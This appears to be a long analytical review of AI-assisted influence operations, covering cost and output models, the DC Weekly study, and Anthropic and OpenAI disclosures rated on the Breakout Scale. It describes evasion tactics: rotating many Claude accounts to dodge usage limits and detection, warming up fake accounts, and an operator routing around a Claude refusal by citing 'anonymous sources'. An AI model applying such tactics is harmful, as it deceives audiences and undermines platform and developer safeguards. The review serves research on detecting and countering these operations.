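The forecasts about behaviour have held up well. Goldstein and colleagues predicted larger campaigns, cheaper versions of existing tactics, and new tactics such as chatbots that talk to people in real time. The African follow-up by Schroeder and colleagues cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles when it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility. OpenAI's finding that operators build AI into existing workflows fits the prediction that existing tactics would become cheaper. As for conversation, Menczer's team found fox8, a network of more than a thousand bots on X in 2023 that promoted cryptocurrency scams and held realistic discussions with human users.

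Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves money if a person still checks every post. Suppose a worker can write *h* posts an hour or review *r*, and a fraction *p* of the model's posts are usable. If running the model costs almost nothing, using it is cheaper than paying the worker to write when *r*/*h* is greater than 1/*p*. If one post in five is usable, the worker must review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one for the model to save money. Models now produce usable posts far more often than that, so most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages, and an agent that posts without review removes that cost as well.

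They expected content to become more persuasive and harder to discover. Laboratory studies support the first expectation, but they don't show that the content would be as persuasive in a real campaign. The fox8 network only partly supports the second. According to Stuff, its accounts evaded both a leading bot detector and models trained to recognise AI text, but the researchers found them because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals to write what the operator wanted.

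### Evidence and prediction

The *Science* article makes an argument about the future and reports no experiment of its own. Schroeder and colleagues call its pathways from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and make money. They cite evidence that language models write convincing falsehoods cheaply and have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, but their real-world examples are not swarms. One is the use of deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Another is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites, a task that requires no personas or conversation. Its apparent aim is to have AI developers' web crawlers collect the articles.

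Nine months later, Schroeder and colleagues, writing on Africa, still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge, judgement and established accounts while models supply volume and variety. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 gave agents more of the work but were crude.

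Schroeder and colleagues' account of the Russian operation of 2016 is also open to dispute. In their preprint, they argue that human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration limited the operation's reach, and that language models remove these limits. But Eady and colleagues found that exposure was mostly among strong Republicans and through ordinary users' retweets, which fits the sceptics' explanation at least as well. The published version of the preprint is more careful and does not attribute the whole failure to technical shortcomings.

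### The objection from ranking

A sceptic can accept all five advances and still doubt that anyone would see the swarm's posts. Platforms rank and filter accounts regardless of who or what writes the posts, and they change the rules when operators exploit them. Goldstein and colleagues recount that Twitter changed the weights in its trending algorithm to reduce the effect of bots. A thousand new accounts may have no readers if nobody follows them.

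Schroeder and colleagues reply that platforms have little reason to try hard to stop fake accounts. The accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users won't leave over fakes they can't recognise. They accept that platforms will act once fake activity drives users away, but expect them to keep it at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

Menczer's essay gives a more direct answer. A swarm can generate the engagement that ranking systems respond to. By replying to and retweeting one another and real users, the fox8 accounts got X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts to more people and gained significant numbers of followers. This is good evidence that ranking alone did not stop an AI-written network in 2023. It is weaker evidence about political operations, because the accounts promoted cryptocurrency scams and some of their followers may have been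 other bots.

One prediction in the *Science* article also supports the sceptics. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that as AI-written posts fill people's feeds, ranking systems and readers may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. They count this as a harm because ordinary people would lose their audience, but a swarm posing as ordinary people would lose its audience too. The swarm would then do best in small forums and group chats, where members read most of what others post and ranking matters less.

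### Testing for a crowd effect

Failing to find swarms on real platforms would not refute this view, because a good swarm would be hard to detect. A better test would keep the claims and the number of posts and views the same, and vary only how the accounts behave. The African follow-up by Schroeder and colleagues proposes simulations that compare centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams, and measure outcomes such as perceived consensus and trust in institutions. Simulated populations, such as the one Olejnik and colleagues built, can show researchers what to look for, but testing whether a false crowd influences people requires human participants.

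The argument from consensus would fail if adaptive agents with distinct voices were no better than scripted accounts at changing what participants thought the majority believed. It would also be weakened if participants came to see the majority differently but did not change their own opinions, their votes or their willingness to speak up. The comparison should include the same number of personas run by people. If those worked just as well, false crowds would be a real danger, but agents would only make them cheaper to create.

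## Scale: what operators gain in cost and output

Both sides expect language models to give operators more posts for their money. The increase depends on how much cheaper each post becomes and how much of an operation's budget goes on writing posts.

### Musser's cost model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of a short social media post written by a person, by a model alone, or by a model with a person checking the draft. The figures for human writers come from reporting on Russian operations between 2014 and 2022, which implies wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser had no good reason to favor any value within those ranges, so the analysis averages the costs from 10,000 random combinations. A human-written post costs 44 cents on average, with a possible range of 6 cents to $1.91.

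Musser estimated the cost of using a language model from 2023 prices. OpenAI then charged $60 per million tokens (pieces of words) of GPT-4 output, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed up to ten times as much for operators who run a model on their own machines, which brings the average to about one cent per post.

In 2023 Musser thought few operators would let a model post unchecked, so most of the analysis covers teams in which a person reviews every draft. It uses the same inequality as Goldstein and colleagues but adds the cost of running the model. Musser assumed that a worker can check a draft 2 to 10 times as fast as they can write a post, a range taken from studies of programmers who use AI coding tools. Averaged over that range, checking takes about a fifth as long as writing, so each draft costs about 9 cents in labor, plus about 1 cent to run the model.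 If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents.

| Who does the work | Wages | Model | Total per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | 44¢ | none | 44¢ |
| A model drafts and a person checks; three drafts in four are usable | 12¢ | 1–2¢ | 13¢ |
| A model writes and nobody checks | none | 1¢ | 1¢ |

The team with a reviewer saves roughly 70%, or about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). It starts to save money once about a quarter of the drafts are usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). Musser found that the price of running the model, which is small compared with wages, had little effect on any of these estimates.

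Musser also asked whether AI companies could remove the saving by detecting and banning operators. After a ban, a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to open a new account, which costs the operator $6.84 on average. If the operator's only alternative is writing by hand, the company has to catch the operator about once in every 25 outputs to make the model not worth using. Free models that anyone can download weaken this deterrent. If a free model works 90% as well, monitoring can add at most about $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the operator will switch to the free model if monitoring adds more than that.

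### Prices since 2023

Musser's prices are now out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI released a small model, GPT-5 nano, at 40 cents per million output tokens, 1/150 of what GPT-4 had cost. This makes little difference to an operation that still reviews every post, because even a free model would only lower the cost of a usable post from about 13 cents to 12. More reliable models would help somewhat more, since the cost would fall to about 9 cents if every draft were usable.

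Cheaper models matter much more for agents, because an agent has to read the conversation and its own notes before it replies. Musser counted only the 40 tokens of the post itself. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, most of them reasoning that no reader sees. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, when reading cost half as much per token as writing, each reply would have cost 18 cents, more than a reviewed post cost, so operators had little financial reason to use agents. At GPT-5 nano's prices, the same reply costs less than a twentieth of a cent. A model that small may be too weak to keep up a persona, but a model priced fifty times higher would still cost only about two cents a reply.

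Some operators already run large numbers of agents. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that groups in China, Iran and Israel are running thousands of autonomous bots.

Removing the reviewer would bring the largest remaining saving, 9 to 12 cents, but then nobody would catch the mistakes. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website discussed below, published articles that still contained the model's notes about its instructions, and these notes gave investigators some of their best evidence.

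### How much of the work becomes cheaper

Musser estimated only the cost of writing, and noted that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for their material than on writing it. Saving 70% on writing would therefore cut the whole budget by much less than 70%.

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of an operation's work *k* times cheaper and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to cost 1 now costs (1 − *s*) for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* for the cheaper part, so output per unit of money rises by a factor of

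1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If writing makes up 30% of an operation's costs and AI cuts that part to a tenth, the operator gets about 1.4 times as much output for the same money, or 1/(0.7 + 0.03). If agents also run the accounts, so that 80% of costs fall to a tenth, the operator gets about 3.6 times as much, or 1/(0.2 + 0.08). Agents would therefore multiply output by about 2.6 compared with using AI only for writing. These shares are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the operator wants more of everything in the same proportions.

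The same relation, which engineers call Amdahl's law, limits how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Even if writing were free, the operation in the first example would gain a factor of only 1.43. Musser's reviewed drafts, which are about 3.3 times cheaper than hand-written posts, would give it 1.26. Such an operation gains little from much better or cheaper text, but a lot from giving the model more of the other jobs.

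Some evidence suggests that writing is often a small share of an operation's work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Internet Research Agency's operation around the 2016 US election as a team of 400 that published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is two or three items per person each week, which Musser's slowest writer could produce in half an hour. The count presumably leaves out much of what the staff wrote, but unless it leaves out nearly everything, they spent most of their time on something else.

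More recent operations also involve a lot of work that a language model can't do, or that the operators don't give it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would cost up to $600,000 a year. One proposal included recruiting local agents and organising large events. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes another Russian operation, in which OpenAI's models wrote social media posts promoting a website but none of the site's articles. At least one article appears to have been copied from Cambridge University Press.

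Even without agents, though, AI can do more of an operation's work than just the writing. Anthropic found a Russian operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to draft employment contracts, score articles by the operation's staff and recommend whom to dismiss. Other operators used it to write training manuals and build databases of people to target. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed an office full of staff.

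Running accounts is the largest job that agents could take over. OpenAI found instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day in one operation, which defended a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. At Musser's rates, a person on an eight-hour shift could meet that quota for two to ten accounts. Running a thousand accounts would therefore take at least a hundred people, while agents need only enough computing power and someone to deal with breakdowns.

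Operators still have to pay for accounts. If phone verification for an X account costs 10 cents and the account posts 20 times before the platform removes it, verification adds half a cent to the cost of each post. That is small compared with the 44 cents a hand-written post costs, but ten times the twentieth of a cent an agent's reply costs. The total cost of an agent's post therefore depends mainly on how long the account lasts.

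### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence of how adopting AI changes an operation's output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded almost everything the site had published. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan outlets. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One of that day's articles contained a stray notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

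The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site's daily output was 2.4 times as high after it adopted AI. Output had dropped in the two months before adoption, so they compared the AI period with the busier months before the drop to avoid exaggerating the effect.

The extra output probably came from parts of the process other than writing, because copying an article takes less work than rewriting it. Notes left in the articles show that the operators also used AI to score possible source articles for importance, which may have sped up selection. AI also gave them more articles to choose from, because they no longer needed sources that already had the right slant. They could take a report from Fox News or a Russian state outlet and have the model translate it if necessary and make it more cynical about the US government.

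The operators may also have hired more people at the same time. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues did not know what the site cost to run and could not rule out other internal changes. Measuring uplift requires a fixed budget, so the 2.4 is only a ratio of posts before and after.

The study also reports that the site covered a wider range of topics, but its measure shows only that individual articles mixed more topics on average. The researchers used a standard statistical method to estimate how each article's words divided among 28 topics, scored how evenly they were spread, and averaged the scores across articles. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A site that published one article on each of the 28 topics would score very low, even though it covered all of them.

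The site's sources and topics give clearer evidence that its content changed. It drew on more kinds of sources, and an automatic classifier found much more about guns and crime in October than in June. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 explains some of the change in the news, but the increase in guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended this change or it was a side effect of using AI.

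To test whether the articles became less persuasive as output grew, the researchers ran an online survey of American adults using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. The final analysis included 880 people, who said how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially compared with people's baseline views. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

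With only ten articles on each side, the comparison is better evidence against a large loss of quality than against a small one. It also compares AI rewrites with human-written articles copied from other outlets. An operator that had been paying inexperienced staff to write in a foreign language might instead see quality improve.

The operators also recovered quickly from exposure. After the BBC and Clemson University identified DC Weekly in December 2023, several very similar sites appeared, posing as local news outlets in other American cities. A site is easy to replace when its articles cost little to produce. Counting posts in the first few months after adoption does not measure this benefit.

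Judging by the mistakes it published, DC Weekly was an AI-assisted operation. Its 2.4-fold increase is therefore evidence about AI as a production tool, not about what agents would add.

### Output in disclosed operations

AI developers' threat reports describe much larger networks, but they don't compare operators' output before and after they began using AI. Their figures mean little unless compared with what the same people could have produced without AI.

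Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that sold influence to clients. The network used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news websites. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material. The network's software prompted Claude to write every article in a fixed format, and sometimes to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

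The total averages only about 127 articles per site. DC Weekly alone published more than twice the total in eight months, many of them before it used AI. If rewriting an article takes an hour, one full-time writer would need four to five years to produce LKM's output. A government could easily hire enough people to do it faster, but an advertising agency would find that harder, especially because the staff would have to write in 20 languages and pass for local journalists in many countries.

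In Bangladesh, one person generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image descriptions supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A script asked Claude for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, so the totals represent about a hundred runs. A busy reporter could write 300 stories in a year. The operator probably saved more work in the next steps, where other software turned the text into video and a script scheduled the YouTube uploads well in advance. The operator went through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Musser's estimate implies that replacing them all would have taken 15 to 58 hours, which is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle.

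A Turkish technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, ran a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia that used about 1,000 fake X accounts. It combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and published rewritten news on a site called Malaysia Pulse. Its software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses.

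Here too, some of the scale was available before AI. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. At the prices NATO StratCom COE recorded in 2022 and 2023, a million fake views cost about €110. The platform's dashboards showed engagement in the millions, but Anthropic could not verify this. AI's most valuable contribution may have been the software, which the operators built using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Building software this way lowers the cost of setting up an operation, which is not included in Musser's estimate of the cost per post.

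OpenAI also describes a much larger Chinese programme. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, with thousands of fake accounts. They also described the teams running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines for monitoring, translation and writing. If the reports are accurate, the programme still needed a large staff even with AI.

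The staff's other duties suggest why, since the programme's tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forging documents, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. At Musser's average cost per post, writing 50,000 by hand would cost $22,000, or about what two of Musser's Russian workers would earn in a year. Even if AI wrote the posts for free, an organisation with hundreds of operators would save very little. OpenAI matched some of the reported activity to real accounts but could not verify the staffing figures, which the user may have had reason to inflate to impress a superior.

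### Less posting on X

Although text has become cheaper to produce, Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russian and Chinese operations on X have posted less since 2024. The company, an American contractor, trained machine-learning models to find accounts that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material, do not admit to a government connection, and either behave automatically or misrepresent who runs them. These accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and their posts did not get longer.

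The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024. Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long period each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their material and reach new audiences, but it infers much of this from the changes themselves.

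The classifiers had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged did not belong in the group, and they missed about 17 of every 100 that did. If those rates stayed the same each year, they could not explain a fall by half. But the classifiers may have become worse at finding the accounts that matter. If real posting stayed constant, the share of it they caught would have had to fall from 83% to about 41% for measured posting to halve. That is a large drop, but the accounts they did find were becoming more like people, and any that had become even more so would be the easiest to miss.

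The estimate of the number of accounts is also rough. Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country and saw no major increase, but the number could double within that range. It infers from the lack of growth that operators are not widely using agents to create accounts. However, its count left out disposable accounts that push a single story and accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, and agents would be well suited to running both. Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down one network of 200,000 accounts. If even a tenth of those were Russian or Chinese, they would outnumber the accounts Two Six Technologies counted for either country in any year.

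The company also sells this kind of analysis and offers the full study on request. Selling such analysis gives it an interest in presenting its opponents as increasingly sophisticated. It has less obvious reason to invent a fall in their output, so the reported halving is probably more reliable than the explanation for it.

In 2026, only 10% of the posts from these accounts contained original content, and the rest reposted other people's. If that is typical, a model that writes for free reduces the cost of only a tenth of such a network's posts.

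### Whether capacity or demand limits volume

AI increases how much an operator publishes only if the operator wanted to publish more but could not afford to.

States could post in enormous volumes long before language models. Musser estimated that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, compared with 15 million for Turkey and 5 million for Russia. He based the estimates on the sizes of the files that Twitter released about networks it had removed. Some of the tweets were crude, such as automated quotations from the Quran, but the totals show that volume was not the difficulty. An operator whose 17 million posts had little effect would not gain much by posting 30 million.

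The fall in posting on X fits this explanation. If the cost of writing had been holding these accounts back, they should have posted more as writing got cheaper. Their operators seem instead to have spent the savings on pictures, translation and more careful behaviour. They may well prefer this, since in the uplift formula a post that draws attention to the whole network can lose the operator more than it gains.

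Another reading is that capacity still matters, but the platform limits it. An account can make only so many posts before it looks automated, so cheaper text helps only if the operator also has more accounts or more convincing ones. This leaves more room for agents to increase output, since they might run many plausible accounts at once that each post slowly. A writing tool and an agent would then have quite different effects on volume, even if both used the same model.

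DC Weekly, which did publish more, faced neither limit. A website's owner can post a hundred articles a day without risking suspension, and a steady flow of news made the site look professional enough for its occasional invented stories to seem believable. LKM also had a reason to publish many articles, because it designed them to raise its sites' position in search results. So operators may well use AI to fill websites while posting less on social media.

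Capacity probably still limits small operators. A province with 300 people on its payroll does not need a model to write 50,000 posts, but the person in rural Bangladesh could hardly have run a video news service alone without AI, and LKM would have struggled to staff 70 newsrooms. For operators like these, the alternative to an operation with AI may be no operation at all. AI could therefore increase the number of operations, as Goldstein and colleagues forecast, even if it adds little to the output of each established one. Two Six Technologies' figures would capture almost none of that increase, because they cover only pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on one platform.

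## Reach: what audiences the disclosed operations found

Much of the evidence on whether these operations reach real people comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic described nine influence operations in its report of September 2026, and OpenAI described nine more in four reports that year. Five of the 18 got into mainstream media, all through outlets that already had an audience.

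### What an AI developer can see

Social media platforms usually discover an influence operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic may see one earlier, while the operators are using Claude to choose targets and draft material. Once the text leaves Claude, Anthropic's investigators have to search public websites for matching text, use data from other companies and read journalists' findings.

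These searches are often incomplete. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found videos that matched the operation's output but could not trace all the channels that had published them. A finding of no engagement may therefore mean that nobody saw the posts, or that the investigators missed the ones people saw. The operators' own reports are a poor substitute. OpenAI found Russian operators taking credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

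Early bans also make operations look less successful than they might have become. Suppose an operation has a 3% chance each month of getting a story into a real news outlet. If the developer shuts it down after three months, the chance that it will have succeeded is about 9%. After two years it would have been 52%. (A ban may not end the operation, since the operators can switch to another model, but the developer's report usually stops there.)

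Other biases work in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, and outsiders are more likely to notice an operation that has found an audience. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company, tipped off Anthropic about an operation in the Central African Republic. Meta tipped off OpenAI about one that published in African news outlets. Both operations are among the five that reached mainstream media. The 18 cases are therefore a poor guide to how often operations succeed, but a better guide to how successful operations reached people.

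### Anthropic's nine cases

The categories in this table are those of Nimmo's Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Who ran it | Main uses of Claude | Category | Evidence of a real audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Russian state-aligned media coordinator | Radio scripts, posts, staff management | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts; local news outlets carried the material |
| LKM | French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Little observable engagement |
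| Malaysia | Turkish technology company | Software for fake accounts, rewritten news | 2 | Only the operators' own unverified figures |
| Russian state media | Staff and contractors of state outlets | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None | A Telegram post with about 2,000 views; text that went out on air |
| Iran | Three state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts | 3 | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards shared the material |
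| Bangladesh | One person supporting an opposition party | Invented news for videos | 3 | Videos on several channels; no wider audience found |
| MEK-aligned | Members of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Posts, impersonation, private conversations | 2 | Real contacts in private chats; public engagement unconfirmed |
| Kenya | One marketer | Batches of 50 posts | 1 | None found |
| United Arab Emirates | One operator linked to government officials | Reports, testimony, files on officials | 3 | Unconfirmed |

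The Kenyan operation is the clearest failure, because Anthropic concluded that its political posts had not reached any real people. The operator supplied talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts that were meant to look like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used this template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

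The Iranian bodies already had a distribution system. One, based in a seminary in Mashhad, directed a "content factory" in which dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports in the voices of invented personas. It paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Another body planned campaigns abroad, where its cultural attachés were "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the story. The plans covered 20 languages, but the audience Anthropic could best document was domestic, on channels already sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards.

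### Checking the ratings

The Bangladeshi operation's rating looks too high. Nimmo's Category Three requires an operation to reach several communities on several platforms. The videos appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but they were aimed at one community, rural supporters of the Awami League, and Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. That fits Category Two, which OpenAI, rating a different operation, described as activity on multiple platforms with little evidence that real people picked it up. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two on similar evidence.

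The Emirati operation's rating also seems to be based on the number of platforms it used. Its operator paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts that attacked the Muslim Brotherhood, but Anthropic could not confirm that the network drew broad public attention. Moving both operations down to Category Two would not change the number that reached mainstream media.

Reach may be the wrong measure for much of the Emirati operator's work. The operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached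 its audience. If the two people did speak, they may have influenced policy more than a popular video would have, even though only a room of diplomats was listening.

### A radio station and state broadcasters

Of the nine operations Anthropic disclosed, only the Central African one was in Category Four. It relied on a radio station. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Most of the material praised Russia, its mercenaries and the Central African government, or attacked France and the opposition. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast it daily on 98.9 FM, and the scripts and staff contracts made it look like the work of local journalists.

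All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which has probably answered to Russia's foreign intelligence service since late 2023. The operators also arranged access to the national broadcaster, offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian state media company's training programme for foreign journalists, in return for airtime. Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the material too.

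Claude refused one of the operator's requests, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. An operation can do harm even if it reaches only a very small audience, in this case the security forces.

Anthropic's rating reflects the kind of channel the operation used, not the number of listeners. The station was on air years before Claude existed, so it did not need AI to build its audience. AI may have helped it fill its schedule more cheaply, or with more propaganda. That would be an uplift in output, but it would be an uplift in reach only if the extra programmes attracted new listeners.

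The same reasoning applies to the Russian state-media case, in which Anthropic removed four accounts. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency, and other outlets repeated them. The editor also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

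A contractor took material from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used Claude to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts based on material from newswires, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service. At least one of these texts aired. Anthropic also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

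Sputnik is openly a Russian state outlet, so writing for it is not covert in itself. The deception lay in passing a story from one outlet to another until several seemed to have confirmed it, and in hiding the state's role on the supposedly independent channel. In at least one case, Claude marked claims as unverified and the operator told it to remove the warnings.

Anthropic gave this case no category. One likely reason is that the scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own channels, while a state broadcaster already reaches the public through its own. The size of a channel also does not show how many people saw a particular item. The one Telegram post for which Anthropic reported a figure had about 2,000 views. Anthropic concludes that Claude let a single employee produce far more than they could have alone, but the broadcasters would presumably have filled the same airtime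 without it.

### OpenAI's cases of 2026

OpenAI uses the same scale. Its February and June reports covered six operations. It reported one more in August, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and two more in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

| Month | Operation | Category | Where people could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 | Argentinian news sites; most Facebook posts had fewer than ten reactions |
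| February | "No Bell", pro-Russian articles about African politics | Low 4 | African news sites; its largest reported Facebook page had about 3,000 followers |
| February | "Fish Food", content for the Rybar network | High 3 | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings |
| February | Chinese "cyber special operations" | None | Many platforms, mostly with little or no engagement |
| June | "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese posts about electricity prices | No separate rating | X; no meaningful breakout |
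| June | "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese posts about US trade policy | 1 | X; little or no engagement |
| August | International Burke Institute, a Russian-promoted research institute | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| October | "Dark Clark", Russian fakes in Latin America | 5 | News outlets in Peru and Poland; a Polish politician responded |
| October | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian articles by invented journalists | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | About a dozen online outlets |

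One batch of posts from "Fish Food" comes close to an experiment on what determines reach. A user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts is a small sample, and their wording differed, but the quality of the writing can hardly explain a gap that large, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

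The other operations lacked such accounts and drew little public attention. In the Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI found versions of the campaign's video on one YouTube channel, none with more than four views. The most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The operators reported losing almost 200 accounts to platform takedowns within days. They also claimed that harassment had led some Chinese dissidents to post less or give up. As with the Emirati testimony, public audience counts would not measure this effect.

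The International Burke Institute had an impressive website but little original content. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the institute attributed to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta found that the operators had also tried to put invented research papers on genuine academic hosting sites, which would have given their material a trusted source outside the institute. Their social media posts still had few views.

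### How the five broke out

Five operations reached Category Four or above: the Central African one, "Trolling Stone", "No Bell", "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". The Central African operation used a radio station that Wagner had set up, and local outlets then carried its material. The other four got real news outlets to publish their articles or report on their fakes. None of the five owed its rating to fake social media accounts. The Russian state broadcasters would be a sixth if a state's own channels counted as breaking out.

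OpenAI sees the same pattern over a longer period. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that across the 30 operations the company has exposed, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

Planted articles rate higher on the scale partly by definition. Category Four means that mainstream media have picked up an operation's material, so an article in a small newspaper earns that rating even if nobody reads it. A post that a hundred thousand people see on X may earn only Category Two. The scale alone therefore can't show that planted articles have more readers.

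Comparisons within a single operation are more useful because the operators and the AI model stay the same. The Facebook pages of "Trolling Stone" typically had a few hundred followers, but some of its articles ran on established Argentinian news sites. "Bogus Bylines" generated batches of comments that drew few likes or replies, but one outlet that ran its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. Follower counts show only how many people might have seen the articles, and Johnson adds that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

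### Planted articles and forged letters

In "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. Using seven invented journalists, they placed almost 100 articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of these under four of the names, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. Some other placements required less persuasion. One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

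"No Bell" used a similar method. Many of its articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's research database, and his photograph matched that of a law student from St Petersburg. Even so, his name was on 53 articles online.

"Dark Clark" earned the highest rating OpenAI has given, mainly because of a letter to schools in Lima. The Russian operators say they sent it from an email address that imitated the regional education authority's, and that they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and in response a far-right Polish member of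 the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry.

A politician's reaction is enough for Category Five. A school that holds an event because of a forged letter has arguably taken concrete action, which would be Category Six. The operators also made fake audio recordings. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson treats such denials as a sign that a story has spread widely, but a government might well deny a rumour about the water supply after only a few hundred people had heard it.

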